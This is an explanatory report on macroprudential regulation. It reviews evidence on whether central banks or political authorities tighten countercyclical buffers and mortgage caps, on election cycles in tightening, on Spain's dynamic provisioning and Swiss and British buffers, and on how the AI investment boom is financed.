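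Public advice is another possible explanation. It fits Norway and Denmark, where ministers who ignored the experts' published advice during these years had to do so publicly. A central bank that sets the buffer rate itself can delay an increase without overruling anyone. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, which the central bank chairs, argued in *Increase of the countercyclical capital buffer* (2022) that high risk appetite, low interest rates and strong growth made it a good time to build up the buffer, despite uncertainty from the war in Ukraine.

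Danish ministers do not always follow the Systemic Risk Council's advice in full. In 2024, the government adopted a separate buffer that the council had recommended for loans to property companies, but lightened the requirement by exempting the part of each loan secured on the first 15% of a property's value. On a loan of 60 million kroner against a building worth 100 million, that exempts 15 million, or a quarter of the loan. The council had not recommended the exemption, but judged that the measure would still deal adequately with the risk.

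All these explanations concern the use of the buffer, which is a fairly easy test of political will because it costs borrowers so little. Ministers who accept the buffer might still refuse a measure that stops people from buying homes.

### Studies that favour central banks

An earlier study, *The Macroprudential Framework* (Lim, Krznar and colleagues, 2013), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about who acts. It examined how long authorities in 39 countries took to respond with macroprudential tools, and found that they acted sooner where the central bank had an important role. According to Edge and Liang's summary, these were responses to upturns in credit, and they came sooner both where the central bank was the only authority and where it chaired the committee.

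Lim and colleagues studied how quickly authorities responded across a range of tools, whereas Edge and Liang studied whether one particular tool was in use. Lim and colleagues also used institutions as they stood in 2011, before many of the committees had been set up, and their sample leaned towards emerging economies. A central bank that already controls a tool can use it quickly without anyone else's agreement, but that advantage matters less for a new requirement that takes a year to come into force. Both findings could be correct, but neither supports a general rule about central banks.

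Limits on mortgages are a harder political test than the buffer. Durante and colleagues studied these limits in 27 EU countries from 2014 to 2024. Central banks alone controlled them in 17 countries, bank supervisors in six, political authorities in three and a committee in one. Countries where the central bank was in charge were 13 percentage points more likely to limit mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes. They were no more likely to cap mortgages relative to the value of the home, but their caps for first-time buyers were 11 percentage points tighter. On a €300,000 home, a first-time buyer would need another €33,000 for the deposit.

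These results favour insulation where Edge and Liang's do not, plausibly because the tools differ. Ministers have more to fear from young couples who cannot get a mortgage than from banks that have to retain some profit. But Durante and colleagues also found that when household debt was high, authorities other than central banks were 52 percentage points more likely to have a cap on loans relative to home values, while the likelihood for central banks hardly changed. Central banks may act early while the others wait until the problem is obvious, or the others may respond to risk while central banks apply much the same rules everywhere.

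Access to data seemed to matter as much as formal powers. Among countries where the central bank was in charge, those with a credit register, which records individual borrowers' debts, were 38 percentage points more likely to cap mortgages relative to home values. The roughly 1,000 quarterly observations behind all these estimates come from only 27 countries, whose authorities and mortgage rules seldom change. Edge and Liang's estimates have a similar weakness.

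Case studies can show what happens between a warning and a decision, which the statistical studies leave out. In *Between technocracy and politics*, Thiemann and Stellinga (2023) followed how the committees in Germany, France and the Netherlands tried to limit the risks of housing booms from 2015 onwards. In each country, officials spent a long time gathering evidence and looking for measures that politicians could accept. Thiemann and Stellinga argue that the outcome depended above all on whether the committee could draw the finance ministry into binding discussions, and on who had the power to activate the measures.

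The power to set mortgage limits sits with a different body in each of the three countries. Durante and colleagues list the committee in France, the financial regulator in Germany and the finance ministry in the Netherlands. The French finance minister chairs the committee, so a minister who agrees that there is a problem leads the body that can act on it. The German committee needs the regulator to act, even when its members agree that there is a problem.

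Thiemann and Stellinga's account helps explain how a ministry's involvement could lead to more tightening. A ministry outside the process can block a proposal late or disown it, which is harder for one that took part in the diagnosis. The benefit comes from committing the ministry to a process, so giving ministers full discretion might not work as well. Three countries, all rich members of the euro area, are also limited evidence for a general claim.

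Some central bankers see the ministry's role mainly as a source of delay. In July 2025, the governor of the Bank of Korea argued that his bank should have its own macroprudential tools, warning that disagreements with the government could make responses slower and less effective, The Asia Business Daily reported. His bank would gain power from the change, but a central bank without these tools does depend on the government's agreement.

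### What later evidence adds

The pandemic tested how quickly authorities could loosen rules. The 2021 version of Brei and Gadanecz's study, *Inter-agency coordination bodies and the speed of prudential policy responses*, found that countries with coordinating committees were quicker to relax rules for individual banks but slower to take macroprudential measures. The published version (2025) also links faster relief to committees with stronger powers and to deeper central bank involvement. This fits Edge and Liang's conclusion that a committee without powers is of little use, and Lim and colleagues' conclusion that central banks act quickly. But this evidence reveals little about tightening, because hardly anyone lobbies against relief.

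More recent work on tightening tends to favour frameworks led by central banks. Durante and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim, Mehrotra and Shim, alongside older work, as evidence that these frameworks respond faster. That evidence supports Lim and colleagues on speed, but it does not overturn Edge and Liang's result, which concerned use of the buffer.

The spread of the buffer since 2021 has made the original question harder to answer. In the European Economic Area, 25 of the 30 countries now have a positive rate, including countries with almost every kind of authority, so a positive rate no longer distinguishes one design from another. Many of the new users simply adopted a neutral rate. Central banks' earlier reluctance may therefore have come largely from the original norm of zero, which would make the rule more important than who applied it.

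A fairer test now is which authorities raise the buffer because of a boom. In Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, which cited cyclical risk for their recent increases, the central bank sets the rate. This is only weak evidence that central banks are more likely to tighten, because they set the rate in 34 of Edge and Liang's 55 countries. Four countries drawn at random from a group with that mix would all have central banks in charge about 15% of the time.

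## Do elections delay tightening?

The effect of an authority's design is hard to separate from everything else about its country. Elections allow a cleaner test, because a country's institutions mostly stay the same between election periods and other times. If politics delays tightening, regulators should tighten less just before a vote than at other times. Müller looked for this pattern around 221 national elections in 58 democracies from 2000 to 2014. The figures below come from the 2019 version of the paper.

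### Comparing quarters in the same country

Müller took changes in bank rules from an IMF database that records them quarter by quarter. The main measure covers the capital that banks must hold against particular kinds of lending, such as mortgages and consumer loans. Each quarter gets a score from −3 to 3, with positive numbers for tightening and zero for no change. In simplified form, the model is:

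change in rules = country average + quarter average + β × (1 if an election follows next quarter, otherwise 0) + economic conditions

The country average accounts for differences in how often regulators tighten, and the quarter average accounts for events that affected every country, such as the 2008 crisis. The remaining difference between pre-election quarters and other quarters is β.

In the strictest version, Müller compared only quarters in the same country and year. Sweden, for example, voted in the third quarter of 2010, so the model compares its second quarter with the rest of that year. This means a housing boom that lasted all year cannot explain the difference. Credit growth, economic growth and bank profits were also much the same before elections as at other times. Müller then repeated the analysis 1,000 times with invented election dates, and only about 1% of these runs produced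 a result as strong as the real one.

### How large the effect is

The estimate of β is −0.020 without economic controls, −0.029 with them, and −0.041 when the comparison is within the same country and year. The average quarterly change was 0.011, so even the smallest estimate is large enough to turn slight tightening into slight loosening.

Across 58 countries and 15 years, regulators tightened these capital rules 51 times, but never in the quarter before an election. Pre-election quarters make up about 6.5% of the sample, so an even spread would have put about three of the 51 decisions there. The shortfall is a 100% reduction, but it amounts to about three decisions. If the 51 decisions had fallen at random, there would have been about a 3% chance of none landing in a pre-election quarter.

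Tightening was rare everywhere. On average, a country tightened these rules once in about 17 years, and 35 of the 58 countries never did, including the United States, Britain, Germany and France. Brazil, India, Israel and Thailand account for more than a third of all tightenings.

Müller overstates the smallest estimate by describing it as explaining about 11% of the variation in policy. The 11% is β divided by the standard deviation of policy changes (0.020 ÷ 0.182). Few quarters come just before an election, so elections account for less than 0.1% of the variance. If a regulator moved a decision from the pre-election quarter to another quarter of the same year, the strict comparison behind the largest estimate would count the move twice, as a missing decision in the pre-election quarter and an extra one in the quarters used for comparison.

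### Which rules and which elections

Müller finds the clearest election cycle in rules aimed at household borrowing, and little sign of one in rules that apply to all lending. The table compares the number of recorded tightenings with the number expected if they were spread evenly across quarters. Reserve requirements are the funds that banks must keep at the central bank.

| Rule | Tightenings | In the quarter before an election | Expected from an even spread |
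|---|---|---|---|
| Capital for particular kinds of lending | 51 | 0 | 3 |
| Caps on loans relative to property value | 64 | 10 | 4 |
| Limits on concentrated lending | 29 | 1 | 2 |
| Limits on lending between banks | 24 | 0 | 2 |
| Reserve requirements, foreign currency | 84 | 3 | 5 |
| General capital requirements | 88 | 7 | 6 |
| Reserve requirements, local currency | 106 | 7 | 7 |
| Any rule | 329 | 22 | 21 |

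The countercyclical buffer most resembles the general capital requirements, which regulators tightened about as often before elections as at other times. The study therefore gives little reason to think that elections delay increases in the buffer. This is consistent with the buffer costing any one borrower little.

The evidence on mortgage caps is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Regulators tightened these caps more often than expected in the quarter just before an election. Müller finds significantly less tightening two quarters before, but reports that quarter because the effect seemed largest there. Choosing the quarter this way makes a chance result more likely to look significant. The evidence on consumer credit rules is also thin, because regulators tightened them only eight times. Most of the evidence for an election cycle therefore comes from capital rules for property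 loans, which regulators tightened 35 times, but never just before an election.

The effect seems to be larger before close elections. The estimate is −0.053 before elections with a narrow winning margin and −0.005 before the others. Müller judged closeness by the actual results because there were too few opinion polls to show which elections had looked close in advance. The effect is also larger before elections held on schedule (−0.035) than before other elections (−0.014), which makes it unlikely that governments produced the pattern by calling elections at convenient times.

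This fits the idea that governments interfere when they fear losing, but again the number of events is small. Regulators did not tighten before any election, close or one-sided, so the difference between the two groups must come from the two times regulators loosened before an election, or from how much tightening the model predicted for each group.

The effect was about twice as large when credit was growing unusually fast. The estimate is −0.086 when credit growth is one standard deviation above average and −0.005 when it is one standard deviation below. In the high-growth case, policy was already looser three quarters before the vote. Regulators may tighten more in booms, as they should, which would put a quarter without tightening further below the norm and could explain part of the difference. Even so, failing to tighten does the most harm during a boom.

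### Late, lost or reversed

Tightening one quarter late does little harm, but never tightening can leave banks and borrowers exposed for the rest of the boom. Müller therefore checked whether regulators caught up in the two quarters after an election, and found no sign that they did. Over the periods before and after the vote combined, policy was still looser than usual, although the estimate is statistically significant only in the strictest version, and only at the 10% level. A slow catch-up would be almost impossible to detect, because three decisions spread over the next two or three years would not stand out from ordinary quarters.

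Sever and Yücel (2022), in *The effects of elections on macroprudential policy*, studied 80 countries from 1990 to 2016 and also found no reversal after elections. But their results differ for the year before a vote, when they found that regulators were more likely to loosen. The effect was stronger in countries with weaker institutions, less openness to foreign capital, lower inflation and less past use of macroprudential rules.

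Müller concluded that regulators held back from tightening before elections but did not actively loosen. They loosened capital rules for particular kinds of lending only 16 times. Two of those loosenings came before elections, compared with the one expected from an even spread. An earlier draft covering 217 elections had also pointed to loosening, and Müller's summary of it reported that regulators were more likely to relax rules of any kind before close elections. The 2019 data still show a slight increase in loosening before elections, with 15 of 166 loosenings in pre-election quarters compared with the expected 11.

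The disagreement matters in practice because a positive neutral rate offers some protection against a regulator that fails to tighten, but none against one that gives in to a request to loosen.

### Central bank independence

The study's comparison with monetary policy is its most important part for the question of delegation. Müller found that central banks with little legal independence tended to cut interest rates before elections, while more independent ones did not. In the model, a central bank with an independence score of zero would lower its rate by about 0.27 percentage points in the quarter before a vote, relative to other quarters. The extra cut disappears at a score of about 0.4. The interest-rate result is significant only at the 10% level, but the result for the growth of central bank reserves, another measure of easy money, is firmer.

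Independence made no clear difference to the capital rules. Outside the euro area, in countries where the central bank makes most macroprudential decisions, the election effect was −0.055 at an average level of independence. Each extra standard deviation of independence shrank the effect by 0.020. On these figures, a central bank would have to be almost three standard deviations more independent than average for the effect to disappear. The likely reasons, as given earlier, are mainly that limits on lending have easily identified losers and that governments can offset them.

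The 0.020 estimate is too imprecise to prove that independence fails. The data are compatible with no benefit, and also with a benefit large enough that a one-standard-deviation increase in independence would remove the election effect. The test also covers few countries, since it leaves out the euro area and every country where another body decides.

Central banks' independence in practice seemed to matter more than their independence in law. The election effect was −0.052 where the central bank governor had previously worked at the finance ministry, compared with −0.008 elsewhere. The effect also disappeared in countries where bank supervisors were relatively free of political influence, as measured by a survey. An independent authority may therefore resist electoral pressure better if its independence extends to supervision and appointments. But countries with independent supervisors probably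 differ from others in many ways, and Müller tested a long list of national characteristics, some of which would look important by chance.

Neither giving the decision to a central bank nor having a financial stability committee that could only advise reduced the election effect by itself. The effect disappeared in countries where a committee could make decisions. This agrees with Edge and Liang's finding that strong committees used the buffer more often than weak ones, but the evidence has two serious weaknesses. First, governments created most of these committees after 2008, so many of the elections took place before the committees existed. Second, France and Britain, whose committees set the buffer, never tightened capital rules for particular kinds of lending between 2000 and 2014. A country that never tightens cannot tighten less before an election, so it appears free of political pressure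 in this test.

The 2023 journal article puts less emphasis on central banks than the 2019 version. In the 2019 abstract, Müller reported limited evidence that central banks were uniquely insulated from election cycles in macroprudential rules. Müller dropped this sentence from the 2023 abstract and instead highlighted that the cycle was stronger where regulators had close ties to politicians and where institutions were poor. The main result and the sample are the same. A 2022 draft with the new abstract still listed central bank independence as a keyword, so Müller probably changed the emphasis rather than abandoning the finding.

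### Voters or banks

If bank lobbying caused the election cycle, the cycle should be stronger where banks have more political influence. Müller found that its strength did not differ significantly according to whether a few banks dominated the market, former politicians sat on bank boards, the law restricted campaign finance, or the central bank's governor had worked in finance. Together with the stronger results for household lending and close elections, this suggests that politicians' concern about voters drives the cycle.

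The test does not measure how much banks influence regulation in general. Banks can lobby in every quarter, and steady pressure would lower the rate of tightening throughout the election cycle without producing a dip before elections. The test therefore does not contradict the evidence that regulators hear mostly from opponents of tightening.

Regulators may also delay tightening for innocent reasons, avoiding any controversial decision shortly before a vote out of respect for the next government or to stay out of the campaign. Müller argues that such caution would reduce loosening as well as tightening, and loosening did not drop in the data. But only one loosening of these capital rules was expected before elections, so a drop would have been hard to detect. Policy uncertainty is a less promising explanation, because the effect was no larger when measures of uncertainty were high.

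### What the replication found

Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025) tested the study in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation - A Replication of Müller (2023)*, issued by the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research. They obtained the same results when they ran the original code on the original data. The main results also held when they measured policy changes in other ways, changed the form of the model and recalculated the margins of error by repeated resampling.

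The election cycle in tightening disappeared when Gáspár and colleagues extended the period with newer data. They also found signs that the original result depended on little variation in policy, as one would expect with 51 tightenings and about three missing ones.

Politics may have changed after 2014, as more countries set up macroprudential authorities and tightening became routine. Newer data may also classify policy changes differently. The simplest explanation is that the original pattern was partly chance, since a few more tightenings before elections would have removed it. The study is best read as a plausible account of 2000 to 2014, not as proof of a regularity that governments should design institutions around.

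Inconsistency in how researchers record policy changes adds to the doubt. Müller compared three databases and found that they often differ on when regulators tightened. For capital rules on particular kinds of lending, the correlation between the main database and one alternative was only 0.05 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). For caps on loans relative to property value, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. The finding that policy was looser on average before elections held in both alternative databases, but a result that depends on three decisions is sensitive to how researchers classified each one.

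The data also end before most countries had started using the countercyclical buffer, so the study cannot show whether elections delayed the buffer itself.

### Popular governments and earlier crises

A government that is gaining popularity from a boom has a reason to let it continue at any point in its term, not only before an election. In *Political Booms, Financial Crises*, Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch (2019) asked whether rising government popularity predicts banking crises. Their sample covers 22 advanced and 40 emerging economies from 1984 to 2010 and includes 57 banking crises.

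The paper measures popularity with a commercial risk rating that scores governments from 0 to 12 on unity, strength in the legislature and public support. The score moved closely with opinion polls from 30 countries. In emerging economies, a rise of one standard deviation in the score roughly doubled the probability of a banking crisis after allowing for credit growth, but the score had no predictive power in advanced economies. Over the five years before the most severe crises, it rose by an average of 54% in emerging economies and fell by 22% in advanced ones.

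Herrera and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters cannot tell whether a boom comes from good policy or from speculation. A government that tightens reveals that the boom is unsound and that its policies deserve less praise for the good times. A government with much popularity to gain may prefer to do nothing and accept a higher risk of a crisis. The temptation is greatest where voters are unsure how good the government is and start with a low opinion of it, which Herrera and colleagues argue is more common in emerging economies.

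Mexico is their main example. The ruling party barely won the 1988 election, and the new president, Carlos Salinas, privatised the banks without adequate regulation. Private credit grew from less than 10% of GDP in 1988 to nearly 35% in 1994, while Salinas's approval rating rose from about 50% in 1989 to 80% in 1993. The party won the 1994 election, and a severe financial crisis began a few weeks later.

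The statistical evidence shows that popularity came before crises, but not that governments blocked tightening. Herrera and colleagues infer that governments did so from the model, because their data do not record the measures that governments chose to avoid. An unsound boom could by itself raise popularity and lead to a crisis, in ways that the controls for credit, growth and asset prices miss. The result also offers little support for insulating regulators in rich countries, where popularity did not predict crises and most early use of the buffer took place.

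Governments often seem to do more than delay tightening. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, examined ten famous booms and busts since the eighteenth century and found that governments had often amplified them by changing regulations, subsidising credit and supervising banks more lightly. According to The New Republic, the cases run from the English stock market crash of 1720 to the crisis of 2008 and include Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Spain and Ireland. Dagher found that governments reversed course after the crashes, sometimes so strongly that they stifled finance.

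A later paper, also called *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022), models one reason why even competent politicians might behave like this. In the model, they may take risks with regulation to distinguish themselves from incompetent politicians, especially when the electorate is polarised.

These histories show how restraint fails over several years, which a comparison of quarters cannot show. They also show the limits of delegation, since even an independent regulator that refuses to supervise banks more lightly cannot stop a legislature from repealing a law.

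Dagher selected episodes that ended badly, so they cannot show how much deregulation raises the risk of a crisis. If governments loosen the rules in nine out of ten booms, whether or not a crisis follows, then nine out of ten crises will come after deregulation even if it does no harm. Measuring the risk would also require data on booms in which governments loosened the rules and no crisis followed, and on those in which a regulator tightened in time.

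## What tightening did to lending and to banks

Spain tightened its rules for banks in 2000, early in a long credit boom, and still had a severe banking crisis after 2008. Its rule, dynamic provisioning, was a forerunner of the countercyclical buffer and the first tool of its kind to go through a full boom and bust. It did little to restrain the boom, but it helped banks keep lending after the boom ended.

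### A rule that tightened by itself

A provision is money that a bank sets aside from its profits to cover loan losses. Ordinary provisions respond to loans that are already going bad, so they are small in a boom and jump in a recession, when banks can least afford them. The Bank of Spain made banks set aside more than they currently needed in good years and let them draw on the resulting fund in bad ones. Trucharte and Saurina, in *Spanish Dynamic Provisions*, give the formula used from 2005, which was roughly:

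addition to the fund = α × growth in loans + (β × total loans − provisions for loans going bad)

β reflects the average rate of such provisions over the last credit cycle. For most loans to small firms, α was 1.8% and β was 0.65%.

Suppose a bank ends a boom year with €100 billion of these loans, €10 billion more than a year earlier, and sets aside €0.1 billion for bad ones. It must add €0.73 billion to the fund (€0.18 billion plus €0.55 billion). If a recession follows, with no loan growth and €2 billion of provisions for bad loans, the formula gives −€1.35 billion. The bank takes €1.35 billion from the fund, and only the remaining €0.65 billion comes out of its profits.

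The tightening did not require anyone to diagnose a boom, so inaction bias could not delay it. But officials could change the formula, and they did so in the middle of the boom.

### Spanish lending in the boom

When lending falls after a rule tightens, it may be because firms want fewer loans. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by examining firms that borrowed from several banks at once. The formula set higher requirements for some banks than for others, depending on the kinds of loans they made. If two banks lend to the same firm and the one with the higher requirement cuts back more, the firm's demand cannot explain the difference.

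The study used the Bank of Spain's credit register, which covers nearly every business loan above €6,000, and had data on more than 100,000 firms and 175 banks. For the 2000 rule, it calculated each bank's requirement from the bank's loans at the end of 1998, before banks could have rearranged their lending to avoid the rule. The table gives estimates from the study's 2012 draft. Credit here means the amount banks have committed to lend.

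| Change | Banks compared | Credit from that bank to the same firm | Firm's total bank credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule introduced, 2000 | Requirement higher by 0.10% of assets | 4 points lower | 1 point lower after two quarters, no clear effect after three |
| Rule modified, 2005 | Requirement higher by 0.14% of assets | 2 points lower | Small and short-lived effect |
| Minimum size of the fund cut, 2008 | The quarter of banks with the smallest funds, against the rest | 9 points higher | 6 points higher |
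| Crisis, 2008–2009 | Fund larger by 0.23% of assets | 5 points higher | 2 points higher |

During the boom, banks with higher requirements lent less. But their customers soon replaced the lost credit elsewhere, and the draft found no effect on firms' total assets, employment or survival. Studying only the banks would have made the rule look effective at restraining credit.

Because this design compares banks with one another, it would miss a fall in lending common to all of them. National figures can help reveal such a fall, but they show little sign of restraint. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero (2013), in *Dynamic Provisioning*, report that credit growth steadied at around 15% a year after 2000 and slowed slightly until 2003, which they attribute mainly to the end of the dotcom boom. By 2006 credit was growing by nearly 25% a year.

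The rule required additions to the fund that took 15–20% of banks' profits before provisions in the boom years, according to Trucharte and Saurina. But joining the euro had brought Spain's long-term interest rates, after inflation, down from 4–5% to around zero. With borrowing that cheap and house prices rising, an extra cost to lenders was unlikely to put off many borrowers.

### Spanish lending in the crisis

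Once the crisis began, firms could no longer replace lost credit by borrowing from another bank, so it mattered a great deal which banks they had started with. Banks granted almost 30% fewer of the applications from firms that were not already their customers. The average firm's committed credit fell by 27% between early 2008 and the end of 2009.

In the published estimates, one percentage point more in buffers led to 9 points more credit for firms, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher chance of survival. One percentage point is a big difference between banks, since the average fund was 1.17% of assets and most banks were fairly close to that. The typical gap between a well-provisioned bank and an ordinary one meant a difference of about 2 points in credit. Having the rule at all may have had a larger effect. If the estimate holds down to zero, a firm whose banks had the average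 fund received about 10 points more credit than it would have from banks with no fund.

Banks with larger funds lent more but shortened their loans and asked for more collateral. Banks with many bad loans benefited less from their funds, perhaps because investors wanted them to hold more capital than the regulator did. When the Bank of Spain let banks run their funds down further in late 2008, the extra credit went disproportionately to small firms with little capital. Jiménez and colleagues think some weak banks may have been gambling on a recovery. The release may therefore have preserved some credit that a careful supervisor would not have wanted.

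### Why Spain still had a banking crisis

The fund was far too small to cover the losses. It peaked at just under €26 billion at the end of 2007, and between 2008 and 2012 banks had to set aside €188 billion in provisions for bad loans. Trucharte and Saurina estimate that the fund could cover 13.7% of that. Even a countercyclical buffer at its usual maximum of 2.5% would have been only about €52 billion, or 28% of those provisions. Banks could also absorb losses with ordinary capital and profits, but many of the savings banks did not have enough. The banks that later needed public money had built up €7 billion in the fund, which Trucharte and Saurina count as money the state did not have to inject.

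The Bank of Spain had also prepared for a milder cycle. Its economists' original simulations assumed a four-year boom with credit growing 13% a year, which would have raised total credit by about 63%. The actual boom lasted eight years and credit grew by an average of 16% a year, enough to more than triple the total.

By 2004, provisions had reached more than 2.5% of credit and nearly five times the value of bad loans, and they looked excessive. Banks complained that their foreign competitors faced no such rule. International accounting bodies objected that it smoothed profits and hid banks' true condition. The authorities loosened the rule by lowering the ceiling on the fund, and Spain's commercial banks as a group were already at the new ceiling by the end of that year. From then on, their funds could grow only about as fast as their lending.

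Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero think the authorities would not have made this change had they known what was coming. Regulators clearly relaxed a countercyclical rule during a boom, under pressure from the industry and with respectable arguments for doing so. The change probably weakened banks' resilience more than it loosened restraint on lending. Credit growth accelerated afterwards, but the loan-level estimates suggest the change had little lasting effect on how much firms could borrow.

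The fund was also harder to use than its designers expected. As the crisis deepened in 2010, investors demanded more capital from Spanish banks, and total provisions rose from 3.4% to 5.7% of credit, although the rule was supposed to keep them steady. In 2011, European authorities refused to count any of the fund as capital. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero conclude that the rule worked as a cushion but did not restrain the cycle. They worked for BBVA, a large Spanish bank subject to the rule, but Fernández de Lis had also co-written the original simulations. Saurina, a co-author of both of the more favourable studies, worked at the Bank of Spain, which designed the rule. The two sides disagree about how well the cushion worked in the crisis, but they agree that the rule did not restrain the boom.

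### The Swiss mortgage buffer

A similar test exists for an actual countercyclical buffer, the one on home loans that Switzerland first activated in 2013. Basten (2020), in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing*, used data in which several banks responded to the same household's mortgage request, so any difference between their offers comes from the banks, not the borrower.

Basten found no evidence that banks rationed mortgages outright. Banks that specialised in mortgages or had little spare capital raised their mortgage rates by an extra 0.08 percentage points, or 480 francs a year on a 600,000-franc mortgage. That increase is about four times the direct cost of a 1% buffer under the earlier assumptions for the Swiss case, which suggests these banks were willing to lose some business. Their mortgage lending slowed, and they rebuilt their capital.

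Overall mortgage growth did not slow significantly. Other banks evidently took on much of the business, and a 2015 draft of the study describes this shift as an intended effect of the buffer. Moving loans from thinly capitalized banks to better-capitalized ones makes the banking system more resilient, even if households end up with just as much debt.

Some lending also shifted between loan types within banks. *The countercyclical capital buffer and the composition of bank lending* (Auer, Matyunina and Ongena, 2022) compared Swiss banks by how heavily the mortgage buffer affected them, and found that business lending grew faster at the more affected banks. This makes sense, because an extra capital requirement on mortgages alone makes other loans relatively more attractive.

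In the 2016 draft, the increase was concentrated in loans to small firms, which also paid higher interest rates and fees. Banks that only wanted more business customers would normally cut rates and fees, so part of the new lending may have gone to riskier firms. A regulator worried only about housing might accept this shift, but one who wanted less credit overall might not, because the buffer had partly moved the boom from housing to business lending.

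### How much restraint leaks away

British regulators used to set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and change it over time. The requirements applied to British-owned banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that regulated banks cut lending when their requirements rose, and that the branches lent more when competing regulated banks faced tighter requirements. This kind of leakage offset about a third of the initial cut in lending.

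Suppose a rule causes regulated banks to lend £9 billion less. If a third of that lending reappears at the branches, total lending falls by £6 billion, so two-thirds of the restraint remains. A regulator who wanted the full £9 billion reduction would have to make regulated banks cut by:

£9 billion ÷ (1 − 1/3) = £13.5 billion

If two-thirds leaked, the necessary cut would be £27 billion. This assumes that the leaking share stays constant as the rule tightens, which is optimistic because a larger gap between regulated and unregulated lenders gives borrowers more reason to switch.

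Total leakage is also probably higher than a third, since that estimate counts only foreign branches. Firms can also sell bonds, borrow directly from abroad or borrow from nonbank lenders. The countercyclical buffer's reciprocity rule should prevent much of the leakage that the British study measured, but it does not apply to bond investors and private credit funds, including those that lend to AI companies.

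Leakage does less harm to resilience. In the example, the regulated banks still have their extra capital even if other lenders make the £3 billion of loans they gave up. But any losses on those loans will fall on lenders that the rule does not cover, and can spread to the regulated banks if they have lent to those lenders.

### Which tools slow credit most

The strongest evidence of restraint comes from limits on borrowers. *Digging Deeper* (Alam, Alter and colleagues, 2025) studies caps on mortgages relative to home value, using an International Monetary Fund database covering 134 countries since 1990. Regulators tend to tighten when credit is growing fast, so a simple comparison would link tight rules with rapid growth even if the rules work. The paper therefore estimates how likely each country was to tighten at a given time, and uses those probabilities to make cases with and without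 tightening comparable.

Alam and colleagues found that tighter caps reduced household credit by an economically significant amount, with relatively small side effects on consumption and output. Larger tightenings had less effect per point cut from the cap, and they suggest leakage as a possible reason. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also found that tools aimed at particular loans had a significant effect on household credit. Narita, Alam and colleagues (2020) cited several earlier studies when they presented the work, in which macroprudential policy contained credit and house prices.

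None of these estimates compares mortgage caps directly with the buffer, but it is easy to see why caps would restrain credit more. A tighter cap can stop a buyer from getting a loan at all, while the affected Swiss borrowers paid a few hundred francs more a year and could try another bank. Because caps restrain credit most, they also have the most obvious losers, and they are the tool Tucker was most reluctant to give to unelected officials. The estimates cover only households, so they are little guide to what would slow borrowing by companies.

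Most of the evidence on companies concerns capital requirements. *Double Machine Learning for Time Series* (2026), which studies Italy, compares earlier estimates and finds that tighter requirements generally reduce corporate lending and output in the short run and raise the interest margins that borrowers pay. But *Macroprudential Policy and Downside Risk* (2026) finds that building up capital in normal times barely reduced GDP in Hungary.

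Timing could explain why these results differ, since a profitable bank can build capital from its earnings while a struggling one has to cut loans. The Hungarian result is encouraging for banks' resilience, because it means they can prepare for a bust with little loss of output. It is less encouraging for restraining credit, because a requirement that seriously slowed borrowing would probably have had some visible effect on GDP.

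### Did banks use the buffers released in 2020?

Research presented at a March 2023 conference suggests that banks kept some of the capital regulators freed during the pandemic and lent some of it (summarised in Columbia SIPA, 2023).

A Bank of England study of British mortgages found that banks used some of the relief to increase their surplus above the requirement, especially if that surplus had been small. The cut affected banks differently because some did more of their lending in Britain. Banks that could expect a larger share of their buffers to be released did not add much to their surplus during 2020, but lent more and took more credit risk. This supports requiring banks to hold capital that a regulator can release, as the positive neutral rate does.

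A study from the European Central Bank compared euro area banks that lent to the same borrower, much as Jiménez and colleagues had done in Spain. Releasing the countercyclical buffer increased lending, as did a permanent change that let banks meet part of their requirements with cheaper kinds of capital. Relaxing supervisors' guidance had little effect. Banks close to their regulatory limits responded most, as one would expect if those limits had been holding back their lending.

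Another paper at the conference, based on the capital targets that 74 European banks announced between 2014 and 2021, helps explain why banks did not use all of the relief for new lending. Banks lowered their targets by less than the cut in requirements, and were slower to run down capital above the target than to make up a shortfall. A regulator who releases one percentage point of capital should therefore expect less than one point's worth of new lending, at least at first.

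The pandemic was an easier test than a banking crisis, because governments supported borrowers heavily and banks did not suffer losses like those in Spain. The Hungarian study covers financial stress more generally and finds that releasing capital raised GDP for about twenty months. But it examines capital regulation as a whole, and Hungary's neutral buffer is very recent.

Restrictions on dividends also seem to have helped. When the European Central Bank asked banks not to pay dividends in 2020, those that cancelled planned payments later lent more and set aside more for losses than banks that had not changed their plans.

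## What financial regulators have done about the AI investment boom

Unlike the booms studied so far, the AI investment boom is still under way, so researchers can compare what regulators say about it with what they do, but cannot yet judge who was right. The Bank of England has warned about the boom repeatedly since late 2025. On 26 November 2026 it warned again, left its countercyclical buffer at 2%, and supported plans to lower other capital requirements for the largest British banks.

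### How companies pay for the boom

A boom's danger to the financial system depends on how it is financed. The hyperscalers, the largest technology companies that build and run data centres, can pay for much of their investment out of profits. If a data centre funded this way proves worthless, the company and its shareholders lose money but nobody defaults. The same is largely true of investment funded by issuing shares, unless investors borrowed to buy them. But a borrower that cannot repay its debt passes losses to its lenders, who may have debts of their own.

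Companies have increasingly used debt to fund the AI boom. The Bank of England estimated in November 2026 that AI-related bond issuance by hyperscalers would exceed $305 billion that year, more than double the 2025 figure, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies. Including chipmakers and data-centre operators, the sector was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, such as the United Kingdom. The Bank expected financing needs to grow again in 2027.

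The hyperscalers' own bonds are probably the safest part of this debt, since the borrowers are very profitable. Data-centre operators and younger AI companies have fewer resources to cover losses. They raise some of their money from private credit funds. The loan terms aren't public, so outsiders find it hard to tell how much a borrower owes or what its loans are worth.

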